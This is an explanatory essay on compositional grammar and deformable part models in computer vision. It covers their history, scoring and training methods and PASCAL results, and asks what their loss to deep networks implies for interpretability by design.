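# Why Compositional Grammar Models of Vision Lost to Deep Networks, and What Interpretability by Design Should Learn

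## What were part-based and grammar models of vision?

Part-based models are computer programs that recognise an object in a picture by finding its parts and checking that they are plausibly arranged. A face, for example, has two eyes, a nose and a mouth at roughly typical distances from each other. Grammar models add rules for building objects from parts, including alternative and optional parts, much as the grammar of a language has rules for building sentences from phrases and phrases from words. A person may or may not wear a hat, and a bicycle may have one saddle or two. A grammar model recognises an object by finding a parse, which is the choice and placement of parts that best fits the image. Researchers worked on such models from the early 1970s until about 2012, when neural networks that learn from raw pixels began to outperform them, and by about 2015 the networks had displaced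 them.

### The task and the scoreboard

Much of the contest was over object detection, which means finding every instance of a category in an image and drawing a box around each. This is harder than recognizing that a photograph contains a dog, because the program must also locate every dog. A detector assigns a confidence to each box it draws. A box usually counts as correct if the area it shares with a human-drawn box is more than half of the area the two cover together. A detector that also reports its less confident boxes finds more objects but raises more false alarms. Average precision (AP) summarizes this trade-off as a number from 0 to 100. It is the percentage of reported boxes that are correct, averaged over confidence cutoffs at which the detector finds different shares of the true objects. AP is calculated for one category, and mean average precision (mAP) is the mean over all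 categories.

For most of this history, researchers compared models on PASCAL VOC, a yearly detection benchmark that ran from 2005 to 2012 and had 20 object categories in its later years, including people, cows, sofas and potted plants. ImageNet is far larger, with over 14 million labelled photographs. In its yearly contest, which began in 2010, programs trained on about 1.2 million pictures and then sorted new ones into 1,000 categories. A neural network won the 2012 contest by a wide margin.

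Raw pixel values are hard to work with because the same coat is bright in the sun and dark in the shade. Detectors of the 2000s therefore began by converting the image into hand-designed descriptors. The most successful were HOG features (histograms of oriented gradients), which count edge directions in small cells of the image and even out differences in contrast. Navneet Dalal and Bill Triggs built a detector with no parts, just one template of HOG features that it tried at every position and size. It won the 2006 PASCAL detection challenge, as Felzenszwalb, Girshick and colleagues recall in *Object Detection with Discriminatively Trained Part Based Models*.

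A convolutional network (CNN) learns its filters from data instead of using hand-designed features. Each layer applies the same small filters at every position, and later filters respond to combinations of what earlier ones detected. End-to-end training adjusts all the stages of such a system together to reduce its final error. Training a detector built on HOG adjusts the template but not the hand-designed features.

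### Blocks, springs and rules

Recognition by parts is nearly as old as computer vision. In the early 1960s L. G. Roberts wrote a program that found the edges in a picture of plain polyhedral blocks and assembled a three-dimensional description from a small library of solids. He assumed that objects "could be constructed out of parts with which we are familiar". Mundy, who took part in the field's early work, quotes this line in his retrospective, *Object Recognition in the Geometric Era*. The work on blocks culminated at MIT in a robot that looked at a structure of blocks and built a copy from a pile. These methods still could not handle curved surfaces, foliage or complicated backgrounds.

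Martin Fischler and Robert Elschlager, at Lockheed, used two-dimensional models instead of three-dimensional ones. *The Representation and Matching of Pictorial Structures* (Fischler and Elschlager, 1973) describes the method using an imaginary reference picture on a transparent rubber sheet. One slides the sheet over a photograph and stretches it to fit, and a match is good if the pictures line up with little stretching. The version they programmed replaces the sheet with rigid pieces joined by springs. Each piece adds a penalty for fitting the photograph badly, each spring adds a penalty for stretching, and the best match has the lowest total.

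The difficulty was computing time. For a picture of 50 by 30 points and a reference of 25 points, they estimated that trying every combination would take more than 10^54 evaluations. Even with six pieces, each confined to ten positions relative to the one before, the search would have taken about two days, so they settled for an approximation. According to *Efficient Matching of Pictorial Structures* (Felzenszwalb and Huttenlocher, 2000), pictorial structures then saw little use for nearly three decades, partly because matching took so much computation. The paper's algorithm finds the best overall match efficiently.

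Springs let the parts move, but the list of parts stays fixed. King-Sun Fu, at Purdue University, worked on letting the list vary. His syntactic pattern recognition treats a pattern as a sentence whose words are simple strokes and arcs. One rule might define a house as a roof above a body, and another might define a roof as either an arc or two sloping lines. A program that applies these rules accepts both kinds of house and reports which kind it found. Fu's 1974 book, *Syntactic Methods in Pattern Recognition*, covers chromosomes and Chinese characters, among other applications. The philosopher Patrick Suppes (1977) admired the book as a survey but wanted a sharper evaluation of each approach's strengths and weaknesses. Rules over symbols also leave out much that can be measured. Tsai and Fu (1980) attached numerical attributes to the symbols and passed them all to a final decision step,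 which brought the grammars closer to the statistical methods with which Fu had contrasted them.

Other researchers modelled objects with three-dimensional parts. Thomas Binford proposed the generalised cylinder, the solid that a cross-section sweeps out as it moves along a curved axis while changing size. A handful of these can describe a coffee pot or a doll. His student Rodney Brooks built ACRONYM, a system that reasoned symbolically about arrangements of such parts, much like a theorem prover. American defence and intelligence agencies tried it on submarines in aerial photographs, but the project was classified and Mundy notes that it is unclear how well the system worked.

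The psychologist Irving Biederman applied the idea to human vision. His *Recognition-by-Components* (1987) proposed that people recognise objects through about 36 simple volumes, which he called geons. He compared them to phonemes, about 44 of which are enough to code every English word. The arrangement of geons matters as much as the inventory, since an arc on the side of a cylinder makes a cup, but the same arc across the top makes a pail. Two or three geons should be enough to identify most objects, even when the rest are hidden. His evidence came from people looking at briefly presented pictures, so it doesn't show whether a computer could find geons in a photograph.

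Programs could not reliably identify an object's parts from pixels. The edge between two faces of a block can vanish from the image if the light strikes both at the same angle, and cluttered backgrounds are full of irrelevant edges. Mundy describes a 1996 comparison of two systems. MORSE recognised objects by geometric properties of their outlines. Shree Nayar's SLAM used no geometry. It compressed many pictures of each object and matched a new image to the nearest. The test used objects with the symmetry of a vase, and there was no clear winner. Both systems did badly when much of the object was hidden. But SLAM could learn a model of any object automatically from pictures, and Mundy credits this with setting the stage for the next decade of research, in which geometric methods lost ground.

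### Pattern theory and the revival

Meanwhile, a more ambitious programme developed at Brown University around the mathematician Ulf Grenander, who called it pattern theory. *Ulf Grenander*, a memoir by Geman and Mumford (2023), describes its two hypotheses: complicated patterns are combinations of simpler ones under specified rules, and the rules have to be probabilistic because rigid ones break. A pattern is a graph of basic parts, called "generators", linked by "bonds". Grenander also insisted that a model cover both the clean pattern and the messy signal observed. Such a model can run in reverse to produce new patterns, and if these do not look like real ones, the model needs work.

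David Mumford, a mathematician who had moved into vision, turned this into a research agenda. The goal in Mumford (1994), *Pattern Theory*, is to reconstruct the hidden state of the world, w, from a signal, f. By Bayes's rule,

p(w | f) = p(f | w) · p(w) / p(f),

so the program should look for the w that makes p(f | w) · p(w) largest, that is, a scene that is plausible in itself and would also account for the image. Mumford's argument against simpler recognisers is that they only encode what distinguishes one category from another. They have no expectation of what the whole signal should look like, and a smudge over a letter or a cough in the middle of a word throws them off. A program that models the smudge can set it aside and read the letter.

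By about 2000, parts had become easier to find. In *Object Class Recognition by Unsupervised Scale-Invariant Learning* (2003), Fergus, Perona and Zisserman modelled an object as a flexible constellation of image patches. The model included probabilities for the patches' appearance, layout and relative size, and for whether they were hidden. Their program learned these probabilities from cluttered photographs in which nobody had marked the object. To keep the computation manageable, it considered only patches that a separate procedure had picked out as distinctive.

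Grammars came back as well. Zhu and Mumford (2007), in *A Stochastic Grammar of Images*, write that grammars had been dormant for a quarter of a century, mostly because of the gap between pixels and symbols, and were returning now that better statistics, better models of local appearance and large image collections were available. Jin and Geman (2006), in *Context and Hierarchy in a Probabilistic Image Model*, built a hierarchy of parts and wholes that found and correctly read more than 98% of the Massachusetts licence plates in a set of pictures from Logan Airport. Licence plates suit a grammar unusually well, but Alan Yuille's group worked on less orderly objects. Long Zhu, Chen and Yuille (2009) wanted a grammar because the number of visible features changes with viewpoint, and a graph with a fixed set of nodes cannot represent that change.

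### Two wings

Researchers in this revival shared a vocabulary but had different goals. The generative wing, which included Grenander, Geman, Mumford and Song-Chun Zhu, wanted to account for the whole image. Zhu and Mumford held that the finished parse should regenerate the picture, with every pixel explained. Training such a model means fitting probabilities to the way objects and their parts vary, and one test of success is to draw samples from the model and look at them.

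Researchers in the discriminative wing wanted accurate detectors. Their training methods choose the parameters that make the fewest mistakes on a set of training images, without modeling how the rest of the image came about. The main example is the deformable part model (DPM) of Pedro Felzenszwalb and his collaborators. It used the Dalal–Triggs template for the whole object and added several smaller part templates that could shift, with a penalty for shifting that works like Fischler and Elschlager's springs. Felzenszwalb and colleagues call grammar models their ultimate goal, but they had noticed that simple models kept outperforming sophisticated ones in vision, speech recognition and translation. They therefore decided to enrich the model gradually and keep performance high at each step.

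The two approaches also needed different image labels. A DPM needs only a box around each object. The positions of the parts are latent variables, which the model must infer because the labels do not include them. On the grammar side, Song-Chun Zhu founded an institute in China with a full-time team to break images down by hand into objects and parts. By Zhu and Mumford's count, it had parsed over 500,000 images, most of them video frames, across 280 object categories.

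Part-based and grammar models were not sharply separate. Zhu and Mumford used discriminative classifiers to propose parts, and Felzenszwalb's group noted that their training method could in principle train a full grammar.

### What they hoped to gain

Both wings expected parts to be reusable. Cars and trucks both have wheels, so a system that has a good model of a wheel should not have to learn it twice. Zhu and Mumford give a measure of what makes a good part. Two pieces A and B of a signal belong together to the extent that

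log₂ [ p(A and B) / (p(A) · p(B)) ]

is large, in other words if they turn up together much more often than chance would have it. The letters of "Constantinople" do so in text, and pairs of parallel lines do so in images.

If parts are reusable, a new category should need few examples, since the system already knows most of what it needs. Zhu and Mumford mention 20 to 100 examples per category, and they report that adding synthetic examples composed by the model improved recognition by over 15% in their group's experiments. They complained that rival learning methods needed too many examples, which was fair, and that these methods hardly generalised to new configurations, which was no longer true once training sets reached a million images.

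Part-based models were also attractive because they tolerated occlusion. A model with parts can find the head and legs of a cow behind a fence and infer the rest, while a template for the whole cow has trouble. In one of Zhu and Mumford's case studies, the program detects a few rectangles in a picture of a kitchen, proposes a larger regular arrangement they might belong to, and then searches for the other rectangles that arrangement would contain, including some that are hidden or too faint to detect on their own.

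The last hope was that a grammar model would output a readable account of the scene instead of just a label. For a photograph of a football match, this would be a tree with the match at the top, the players, field and spectators below it, and faces and patches of texture further down. Researchers who built discriminative models promised less, but a DPM does at least show where it placed each part.

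### Readable by design

That last hope is why a defunct line of vision research still matters. The networks that won are hard to read because their knowledge is stored in millions of numerical weights, and nobody chose what any one weight should stand for. One response is to train an ordinary model and then try to explain it, which is called post-hoc interpretation. The explanation may be plausible without being faithful, that is, without describing what actually caused the output. The alternative is interpretability by design, which means choosing the architecture or training method so that people can read how the model decides. A transparent model usually takes more resources or is less capable than an ordinary one, and this disadvantage is called the interpretability tax.

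Grammar models are a well-documented case in which designs with named parts and explicit rules competed on common benchmarks against designs without them. The field could have accepted lower accuracy in exchange for readable models, but within about three years it had chosen not to. This does not show that readable models always lose. Readability was only one of their builders' aims, and hardly the main one for those who worked on discriminative models. The detectors that lost also combined explicit parts with hand-designed features, two choices that can be made separately. The prospects for interpretability by design are poor if the detectors lost because of their parts, but this history is much weaker evidence against it if the features were responsible.

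## How did a grammar model find an object in an image?

The grammars that competed on PASCAL VOC kept the scoring method of the deformable part model (DPM) and added rules about which parts to look for. A DPM scores every position in an image where the object might be, and positions with high scores become detections.

### Templates at two resolutions

The program first converts each 8-by-8-pixel cell of the photograph into HOG features. The standard version has 36 numbers per cell, because it measures nine edge directions and adjusts each for contrast in four ways. Felzenszwalb and colleagues found that 11 combinations of these numbers worked just as well. They settled on 31 features, only some of which distinguish dark-to-light edges from light-to-dark ones, because the distinction helped with some categories and hurt with others.

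A template has a fixed size, but objects appear at many sizes, so the program shrinks the photograph in small steps and computes the features again for each copy. The resulting stack of feature maps is called the feature pyramid. A template that matches a distant pedestrian in the full-size picture can match a nearby one in a reduced copy. During detection, the pyramid has ten levels for each halving of the image's resolution, and coarser steps would make detection less accurate.

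Each template, called a filter, is a rectangular grid of weights. To compute a filter's response at a position, the program multiplies each weight by the matching feature underneath and adds up the results (a dot product). The response is high where the image has edges in the directions that the filter weights heavily.

Each DPM has one root filter, which covers the whole object coarsely, and several part filters, which cover smaller regions at twice the resolution. In a model of a face, the root filter might capture the outline and the part filters the eyes, nose and mouth. Every part has an anchor, which is its ideal position relative to the root. The part may move away from its anchor at a price, the deformation cost, which is a quadratic function of how far it moves. The score for placing the root at p₀ and the n parts at p₁ to pₙ is

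score(p₀, …, pₙ) = Σᵢ₌₀ⁿ Fᵢ · φ(pᵢ) − Σᵢ₌₁ⁿ dᵢ · (dxᵢ, dyᵢ, dxᵢ², dyᵢ²) + b.

Here Fᵢ is a filter and φ(pᵢ) stands for the features under it, so the first sum adds up the filter responses. In the second sum, dxᵢ and dyᵢ are the horizontal and vertical distances of part i from its anchor, and the four numbers in dᵢ set the penalty for moving it. If dᵢ is (0, 0, 1, 1), the penalty is the squared distance. Training can also produce a part with a small penalty for moving vertically and a large one for moving horizontally. The constant b makes the scores of different models comparable.

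### Searching all the placements

Suppose an image has a single row of positions, and a model has a root and one part, the head. At one placement of the root, the root filter scores 1.0 and the head's anchor falls on position 3. The head filter's responses are 0.4 at position 3, 1.5 at position 4 and 2.0 at position 5, and the deformation penalty is 0.5 times the squared shift from the anchor. The head would therefore contribute 0.4 at position 3, 1.5 − 0.5 = 1.0 at position 4, and 2.0 − 2.0 = 0 at position 5. The best choice is position 4, even though the filter responds more strongly at position 5, and the total score is 1.0 + 1.0 = 2.0.

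A real model has six or eight parts, each with a huge number of possible positions. There are too many combinations to try, but the DPM doesn't need to try them all, because each part is connected by a spring only to the root. Once the root is in place, the program can choose the best position for each part separately. Felzenszwalb, Girshick and colleagues (2013) explain in *Visual Object Detection with Deformable Part Models* that with n parts and k positions, this takes about n × k steps for one root position and n × k² for all of them.

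That is still slow when k is large. The program saves more time with dynamic programming, solving small subproblems once and reusing the answers. For each part, it computes a new map that gives the highest score the part could contribute from each anchor position. In the example above, the responses 0.4, 1.5 and 2.0 become 1.0, 1.5 and 2.0 (if the head has no useful response elsewhere). High responses spread to their neighbours and lose value with distance. An algorithm called the generalised distance transform computes the whole map in time proportional to k, which reduces the total to about n × k steps. The program then scores each root position by adding the root response to one entry from each part's map. It also records the best position for each part, so it can report the parts along with the object.

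One set of springs cannot fit both the side view and the front view of a bicycle. The full system therefore uses a mixture of several DPMs, called components, for each category, and takes the best-scoring component at each position. Neighbouring positions often produce detections of the same object, so the program keeps the highest-scoring box and discards others that this box mostly covers. It can also use the positions of the parts to adjust the edges of the box, and use other detections in the picture as context. For example, a high-scoring sofa detection makes a car less likely.

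Felzenszwalb and colleagues' system took about two seconds to search one image for one category on an eight-core desktop computer. Many of its training pictures of cats showed only the face, so one component of the cat model became a detector of cat faces. The 20 most confident false alarms for cats were all real cat faces, counted as errors because the boxes left out too much of the cat.

### Learning from boxes alone

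The training labels are only boxes, so the choice of component is a latent variable, like the positions of the parts. The latent support vector machine (SVM) is the method for learning with such variables. An ordinary SVM looks for weights that give positive examples a score of at least 1 and negative examples a score of at most −1, while keeping the weights small. It permits violations but penalises them.

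To fit a DPM into this scheme, one puts all the filter weights, deformation costs and constants into a single long list, β. For an image window x and a choice z of component and placements, the score is then the dot product of β with a list of measurements Φ(x, z). The score of the window is that of its best placement,

f(x) = max over z of β · Φ(x, z),

and training minimises

½‖β‖² + C Σᵢ max(0, 1 − yᵢ f(xᵢ)),

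where yᵢ is 1 for an object and −1 for background, and C sets the price of violations.

Learning a head filter is circular because it requires knowing where the heads are, which in turn requires a head filter. The latent SVM therefore alternates between two steps. It uses the current model to find the best placement of the parts in each positive example, then holds those placements fixed and retrains the weights. Retraining the weights is a convex problem, so this step cannot get stuck in a solution that is only locally best.

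Negative examples don't need this treatment, because a picture without people has no correct position for the head, and every placement should score low. The second step is convex only because of this difference between positive and negative examples.

The procedure as a whole can still settle on a poor model, so the starting point matters. The program sorts the training boxes by their proportions, divides them into as many groups as there are components, and trains an ordinary root filter for each group. It then places part filters over the regions where the root filter has the largest positive weights. The 2010 system used six parts per component and a later version used eight. The training data doesn't label parts such as heads or shoulders. People give these names to some of the filters afterwards.

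The model must also learn to reject background. A single photograph can contain 100,000 windows without the object, nearly all of them easy to reject. The program trains on a small set of these windows, drops those that the new model rejects comfortably, and searches the background photographs for hard negatives, which are windows that the model gets wrong or almost wrong. Felzenszwalb and colleagues proved that repeating this process gives the same model as training on every window at once, as long as the placements in the positive examples stay fixed. In practice, they stopped after a set number of rounds. Training one model took about four hours.

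Adding parts improved accuracy, but so did using a mixture of root filters. On the people in PASCAL 2007, Felzenszwalb and colleagues report an AP of 12 for a single root filter and 30 for a mixture of three. Adding left- and right-facing versions of each component raised this to 31, and adding parts raised it to 42. The system won the PASCAL detection competition in 2008 and 2009. In 2010 three entries had a higher mAP, and all three were extensions of it. Accuracy varied widely between categories. On the 2010 data, the basic system scored 50.8 for bicycles and 7.6 for potted plants.

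### From a list of parts to a set of rules

A mixture of DPMs handles variety by using a separate model, called a component, for each case. The three components for people seem to correspond to a head and shoulders, an upper body, and a whole standing person. Each learns its own head filter from its own share of the training pictures, even though a head looks much the same whether or not a desk hides the legs. Adding components would leave each with less data. A slide by Girshick, Felzenszwalb and McAllester presenting *Object detection with grammar models* shows people in a helmet, in a ski cap with no face visible, in a pirate hat, and holding a glass. A mixture can't have a component for every such combination.

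Grammars deal with this by making the choices separately. Girshick, Felzenszwalb and McAllester, in *Object Detection with Grammar Models*, the 2011 paper, use two kinds of symbols. Terminals are filters that the program can match directly to the image. Nonterminals are more abstract things, such as "person" or "head", which rules expand into other symbols. A rule, or production, has the form

X(ω₀) → { Y₁(ω₁), …, Yₙ(ωₙ) }, with score s.

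A grammar rule lets the program replace symbol X at location ω₀ with symbols Y₁ to Yₙ at their own locations, where a location includes a position and a size. Some rules place the new symbols at fixed offsets. Others shift a single symbol and apply a quadratic penalty for the shift.

The program applies rules until only filters are left. The record of these steps is a derivation tree, T, with the whole object at the top and the filters at the bottom. Its score is

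score(T) = Σ s(r) over the rules r used + Σ score(A, ω) over the filters A placed at locations ω.

A DPM is a very small grammar of this kind. One rule splits the object into a root filter and parts, and each part has a rule that lets it shift. In a larger grammar, a symbol may have several rules, which give it alternative forms. A part is optional if one rule includes it and another leaves it out. If several rules share a symbol, every training example that uses any of those rules helps to train its filters. The search again uses dynamic programming, working upwards from the filters to compute the best score for each symbol at each location and choosing the best rule wherever there is more than one.

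The earlier example can now have a lower body. The root and head still contribute 2.0, and the grammar has two rules for what lies below:

| Rule | Rule score | Filter score | Contribution | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower body visible | 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 2.3 |
| Lower body occluded | −0.2 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 2.7 |

The filter in the second row matches an occluder, such as the edge of a table. The best parse scores 2.7 and places the head at position 4, with the lower body occluded. Without an occluder to match, the second rule would contribute −0.2 and would not be chosen. The program therefore labels a missing lower body as occluded only when there is some evidence of an obstruction, and even then it would choose a visible lower body that scored more than 0.7.

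### A grammar for people

The 2011 person grammar has six main parts, stacked from the head and shoulders down. Its start symbol has six rules. One places all six parts, and the other five place the top one, two, three, four or five parts respectively, with an occluder below them. Girshick and colleagues reasoned that if part of a person is missing from a picture, an object in front or the edge of the image must be responsible.

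Each part has two mirror-image forms, and the program chooses between them independently for each part. In the older mixture, the whole component had to face one way. The top two parts also have smaller movable subparts, three in one and two in the other. For large people, these subparts use a finer level of the feature pyramid. Small people have no finer level, so an alternative set of rules uses the ordinary resolution.

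The researchers wrote all these rules by hand and used training to set the filters, deformation costs and rule scores. They began by training one filter on fully visible people and slicing it into six pieces, one for each main part.

They also changed the training method. The latent SVM classifies each window as positive or negative, but a detector produces a derivation with a particular box, which may fit the labelled box well or badly. The new method, a weak-label structural SVM, compares possible derivations for the same person, using the benchmark's measure of how much two boxes overlap. Training raises the score of the best derivation whose box has an overlap of at least 70% with the label, and lowers the scores of competing derivations with an overlap below 50%. The labels are weak because they give only a box, while the output is a full description of the visible parts.

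The grammar reached an average precision (AP) of 47.5 for detecting people in PASCAL 2010, against 44.4 for the mixture of part models that had won the person category in its track of that year's competition. Using other detections as context raised the grammar's score to 49.5 and the mixture's to 47.5. A rival system called poselets scored 48.5, but it was trained on detailed labels of people's poses, while the grammar needed only bounding boxes.

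Since the new system changed both the model and the training, Girshick and colleagues tested the four combinations on PASCAL 2007:

| AP for people | Latent SVM | Weak-label structural SVM |
|---|---|---|
| Mixture of part models | 42.6 | 43.2 |
| Grammar | 45.3 | 46.7 |

The grammar's structure added 2.7 points with the old training and 3.5 with the new. The new training added 0.6 points to the mixture and 1.4 to the grammar. Most of the gain therefore came from the structure, and the two changes together added slightly more than the sum of their separate effects.

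The grammar's subparts contributed much more to its score than the occluder or the mirror-image forms did. These subparts are small movable parts at high resolution, and a DPM already has parts like that. The score fell from 46.7 to 40.6 without them, below the plain mixture's, but only to 45.5 when either the occluder or the mirror-image forms were removed.

This was a success on a hard benchmark, and the model's output showed which parts of a person it had found and where it inferred that the view was blocked. But the result covered only one of 20 categories, and experts had designed the model's structure for that category. In some correct detections, the model still misinterpreted the image, either choosing a partial view when nothing was hidden or missing an occlusion.

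### Choices, relations and probabilities

Zhu and Mumford wanted a grammar that would cover whole scenes and assign probabilities to them. Their And-Or graph is a diagram of everything the grammar allows. An And-node splits a thing into parts that must all be present, an Or-node is a choice between alternatives, and terminal nodes correspond to pieces of the image. A clock, for example, is an And-node because it has hands, a frame and numbers. The hands are an Or-node because there may be three, two or none, and the numbers may be Arabic, Roman or missing. Making all the choices relevant to a particular picture gives a parse graph, which describes one clock.

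A small graph can describe a very large number of objects. In Zhu and Mumford's example, the top node has three components. Each component comes in three versions, each version has three pieces, and each piece has three forms. The graph has 81 terminal nodes and allows 81³ = 531,441 configurations.

So far this resembles the grammar for people, but the And-Or graph also has horizontal links for relations between nodes. The hands of a clock share a hinge, the rings of its frame have the same centre, and the numbers lie around a circle. These relations enter the probability of a parse graph, pg:

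p(pg) = (1/Z) exp(−E(pg)),

E(pg) = Σ λᵥ (choices at the Or-nodes) + Σ λₜ (shape and appearance of the pieces) + Σ λᵢⱼ (relations between pairs).

E is the energy, and a lower energy means a more probable parse. Z is a constant that makes the probabilities of all possible parse graphs add up to 1. Each λ is a function that gives the penalty for a choice or measurement. For the Or-nodes, it is the negative logarithm of how often the choice occurs. If 80% of the clocks in the training set had two hands, choosing two hands would add about 0.2 to the energy, while an option found in 15% would add about 1.9.

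With the first sum alone, the model is a stochastic context-free grammar, in which the probability of a parse is the product of the probabilities of the rules it uses. One can learn these probabilities by counting how often each rule is used in pictures that people have already parsed. But each choice ignores how its results fit with everything else. In an experiment that Zhu and Mumford describe, clocks drawn at random from such a grammar had the right parts in absurd places. The learning program then compared these clocks with real ones, found the relation on which they differed most, and added it to the model. After it added relations for position, relative size, the hinge and containment, random samples from the model looked like clocks.

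The relations make the model more realistic but harder to compute with. Nobody can calculate Z by listing every parse graph, so the learning program estimates what it needs from random samples. Parsing a new image is also difficult. The program keeps a list of candidates for each node and uses the parts it has accepted to predict others, as with the rectangles in the kitchen. Tu (2015) proved in *Stochastic And-Or Grammars* that finding the most probable parse is NP-hard, even without relations across different branches of the tree, which means that no known fast method solves every problem of this kind. Tu's exact algorithm builds increasingly large compositions from the pieces in the image, and it is practical only if few of the possible combinations are valid. The DPM, which Tu shows to be essentially a special case of an And-Or grammar, avoids the problem by letting each part interact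 only with the root.

A grammar rule for sentences only has to combine neighbours on a line, but image patches also have neighbours above and below. A program that merged the patches of a cheetah one at a time could therefore build the same cheetah in an enormous number of ways. To avoid this, Zhu and Mumford advise grouping the patches of a region in a single step instead of using rules that add them one by one. However, an image grammar can stop before dividing an object into all its parts. It may represent a distant face as a single small template, without separate eyes or a mouth.

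### Making the parts fit

Jin and Geman's model for reading licence plates consists of about 500,000 units called bricks. The lowest bricks stand for pieces of characters at particular positions, and higher ones stand for characters, strings of characters and whole plates. Each brick is either off or on, and a brick that is on selects one of several permitted sets of bricks below it. For example, an "8" brick selects three pieces that together make an 8. Several objects can share a brick, which an ordinary formal grammar does not allow. An image may contain any number of plates.

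The simplest version of the model, which Jin and Geman call the Markov backbone, gives each brick its own probabilities for being off and for selecting each set. The choices are independent, except that a brick must be on if one above it has selected it. A random four-digit string from this model read 4850, but the pieces of each numeral were badly aligned. Because the model permitted many malformed arrangements as well as real licence numbers, a detector based on it would raise false alarms.

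One remedy is to add details such as position and stroke width to the state of every brick, so that a rule can require them to match. The number of combinations soon becomes unmanageable. Jin and Geman instead kept the backbone and multiplied its probability, P₀, by a correction for each composite brick that is on:

P(I) ∝ P₀(I) × Π pᶜ(a) / p⁰(a).

Here I is an interpretation of the image, and a measures how the components of a brick fit together, such as the relative positions of four digits. The numerator pᶜ(a) is the probability of this arrangement when the digits really do form a string. The denominator p⁰(a) is its probability when the digits are positioned independently. If even spacing is 20 times as common in real strings as in accidental ones, it makes the interpretation 20 times as probable, while a crooked arrangement makes it less probable. The pieces of 8502, a corrected random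 string, fitted together properly.

The correction removes the independence that makes simpler models easy to compute. Finding the best interpretation of a whole image is again NP-hard, so the program approximates. It first looks for pieces of characters, using a threshold low enough to miss almost none, which means many of the pieces it finds are false. It combines these into candidate characters, strings and plates. Then it starts with the best candidate and repeatedly adds the compatible candidate that most improves the interpretation. A false piece of a letter is usually dropped at this stage because the pieces around it don't form a letter.

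Jin and Geman also made the lowest bricks insensitive to lighting. Each of these bricks specifies which pixels should be darker than others, and the program uses only the ranking of their brightness, which stays the same if the whole plate is in shadow. They tested the program on 385 photographs with readable plates in the standard Massachusetts format. That format specifies in advance what the higher bricks should be, and no one can write a similar specification for a sofa or a dog.

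### Learning the rules themselves

Hand-written rules were a serious limitation for covering thousands of categories. Zhu and Mumford wrote in 2007 that there had been no significant work on discovering the structure of an And-Or graph automatically. *Learning Grammatical Models for Object Recognition* (Aycinena, Kaelbling and Lozano-Perez, 2008) was among the early attempts to learn grammars instead of writing them by hand. Its grammars were meant to share parts between related classes, so that what a program learned about one class would carry over to others. In 2011, Girshick and colleagues still listed discovering the structure automatically as a significant challenge.

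A program cannot try every possible rule, because the number of ways to divide an image patch into parts grows exponentially with the patch's size. Allowing only some divisions, such as horizontal and vertical cuts, reduces that number, but the grammar can then express less.

In 2013, Tu, Pavlovskaia and Zhu, in *Unsupervised Structure Learning of Stochastic And-Or Grammars*, proposed a method that starts with a grammar that has simply memorised its training data. It has one rule for each training image, which lists the pieces in that image. This grammar fits the data perfectly and says nothing about new images. The program then looks for changes that increase

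P(G | X) ∝ exp(−α‖G‖) × Π P(xᵢ | G),

where G is the grammar, ‖G‖ is its size, α is a constant and the xᵢ are the training images. The first factor favours small grammars and the second favours grammars that make the training images probable. A good new rule replaces many repeated lists with one shared description and so makes the grammar smaller, without losing much of the fit.

The new idea was to add alternatives and combinations together. Suppose that animal faces in the data have three kinds of ears, two kinds of eyes and four kinds of noses. A program that learns only combinations will miss any that are absent from a small training set, while adding a set of alternatives by itself usually lowers the score above, even if the true grammar contains that set. Tu and colleagues therefore add a fragment with an And-node at the top and an Or-node for each component. A single fragment then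 covers 3 × 2 × 4 = 24 faces, including some missing from the training set. At each step the program searches for the fragment that improves the score most, and it stops when none does.

The method worked on several kinds of data. One test used 61 videos of indoor activities in which people had already marked simple actions such as sitting and standing. The program learned from 55 of them and then searched the other six for longer events. A harder version of the test split the two most common actions into random subtypes. On that version, the best variant of the method scored 0.81 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.58 for the better of two earlier methods. This is weak evidence because there were only six test videos.

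For images, Tu and colleagues used 320 pictures of the faces of bears, cats, cows and wolves. They measured perplexity, which is lower when a grammar assigns higher probability to pictures it was not trained on. Their grammars averaged a perplexity of 67.5, against 129.4 for an earlier method of learning And-Or rules, which is a large improvement in predicting how the pieces of a face go together. But the program reduced each picture to a small vocabulary of standard patterns before it learned the grammar, and it did not have to find a face in a cluttered photograph, as a PASCAL detector must.

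## What held grammar models back before 2012?

In 2010, before neural networks overtook part-based detectors, Felzenszwalb and colleagues, who built such detectors, suggested that simple models kept beating the richer ones they hoped to build partly because rich models are hard to train. An SVM can be trained to produce a single rigid template directly from bounding boxes, but training a model with parts also requires inferring latent variables, and training a grammar requires a whole derivation for every example. Until shortly before then, systems that predicted each word from the few words before it had also beaten grammar-based systems in speech recognition and machine translation.

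Other possible explanations are that HOG features may have discarded too much of the image, the training sets may have been too small, or the hand-written structure may have contributed little. Several groups tested these explanations between 2011 and 2015, mostly on the DPM, which had public code. A DPM is a very small grammar, so the results apply only indirectly to larger ones.

### Hard to train

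*Training deformable part models with decorrelated features* (Girshick and Malik, 2013) examined the components of the training procedure separately. The paper started with a crude method, latent LDA (linear discriminant analysis), which does not search photographs for hard negatives. Latent LDA summarises the background by the mean and covariance of its HOG features, computed once for all categories. A formula then gives the best filters for any placement of the parts. Like the latent SVM, the method alternates between placing the parts and recomputing the filters.

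Girshick and Malik then restored the missing pieces of standard training one at a time, while keeping the part placements that the crude method had chosen for the training objects.

| Training method | mAP on PASCAL 2007 |
|---|---|
| Latent LDA alone | 18.0 |
| With learned deformation costs, filter strengths and constants | 24.4 |
| With each filter also retrained separately as an SVM | 30.7 |
| With all parameters trained jointly | 34.5 |

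Training the filters jointly instead of separately improved performance by about 4 points on average, and by nearly 10 for motorbikes and people. The steps ranked in the same order on PASCAL 2011.

The standard latent SVM, which estimated the part placements itself, also scored 34.5, so the crude method's guesses were just as useful for training. This seems to weaken the 2010 explanation that guessing the latent variables was the difficult part. But both methods started from the same heuristics for grouping the examples, and both could have ended up with equally poor parts.

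A shortage of background photographs was not the problem either. The faster method still reached an mAP of 32.3 with 200 of them per category instead of about 2,300. Its median training time in that setting was 20 minutes, compared with 78 minutes for the public DPM code.

### Finding parts and arranging them

Zhu and Mumford instead suspected that the main obstacle to robust, large-scale vision was weak knowledge representation and top-down inference, meaning that programs encoded too little about how objects and scenes fit together. If so, a detector should improve when a person does the reasoning about how parts are arranged.

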